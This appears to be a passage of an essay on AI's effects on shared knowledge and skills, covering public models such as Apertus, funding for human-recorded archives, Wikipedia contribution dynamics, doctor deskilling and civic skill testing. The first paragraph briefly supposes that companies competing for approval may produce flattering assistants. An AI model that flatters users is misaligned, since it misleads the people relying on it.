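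Using several AI models helps most when they make different mistakes, which is more likely if they were trained on different material. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. Public models of this kind could serve languages and regions that companies neglect, but a government that pays for a model may also want to control what it says. An independent body should therefore run the model, and citizens should be free to use others. If companies compete for users' approval, however, the most flattering assistant may win.

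### Paying for human knowledge

AI can summarise what people know about the wood only if somebody records it. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model how people and AI jointly fill a shared archive such as Wikipedia:

change in the archive's size = human contributions + AI contributions that moderators admit − items lost

In Nettasinghe and Zhao's model of an archive that people and AI both add to, people contribute more as their skill rises. They improve by studying the archive and by asking an AI, and both work less well if the archive's quality falls. People then become less skilled, contribute less and ask the AI more, which can lower the archive's quality further. Stricter moderation can interrupt this loop if AI answers are poor. When they fitted the model to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, they found that AI additions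 rose while human contributions fell. The comparison is only between two periods, so other changes over the same years might explain part of this.

Public money could pay for work that, according to the model, may shrink, such as winter wildlife surveys, flood records and reporting on council meetings. Some evidence suggests this work also benefits people who don't read it. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Gao, Lee and Murphy found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after newspapers closed, apparently because fewer people were watching how officials spent money. On a debt of $50 million, that adds $25,000 to $55,000 a year in interest.

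Governments that fund reporters may favor friendly ones, so an independent board should distribute the money under published rules. Taxpayers might also object that AI companies will train on the resulting records without paying. A levy on those companies could cover some of the cost. People would still have to want to use the records themselves. If residents read only an AI assistant's summaries of them, the funding will preserve the knowledge but not the skill of interpreting it.

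### Testing what people can do unaided

Medicine provides an example of how to check for lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type they were looking for in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, and differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. But hospitals would not have noticed the fall if they had measured only AI-assisted examinations.

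Democracies could run similar checks on civic skills. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Its latest round, in 2022 and 2023, is a useful baseline because few people had used chatbots for long by then. A civic version could ask a random sample of adults to find the changes in a revised plan, notice what a summary leaves out and explain the best case for a view they reject. Councils could test their planning officers in the same way.

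A reliable survey would be expensive because it would need many participants. If half of adults could do a task at first, each round would need about 4,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. Repeated tests could reveal a decline, but to find out whether AI caused it, researchers would also need to record people's use of AI or randomly offer some of them extra practice.

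The strongest objection is that a government could use poor scores as an excuse to ignore people, much as Southern US states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Participation should therefore be voluntary and anonymous, and no result should affect anyone's rights. The questions should also not test whether people hold the right values, because a government that scored its citizens' convictions would threaten the freedom that Article 18 protects.
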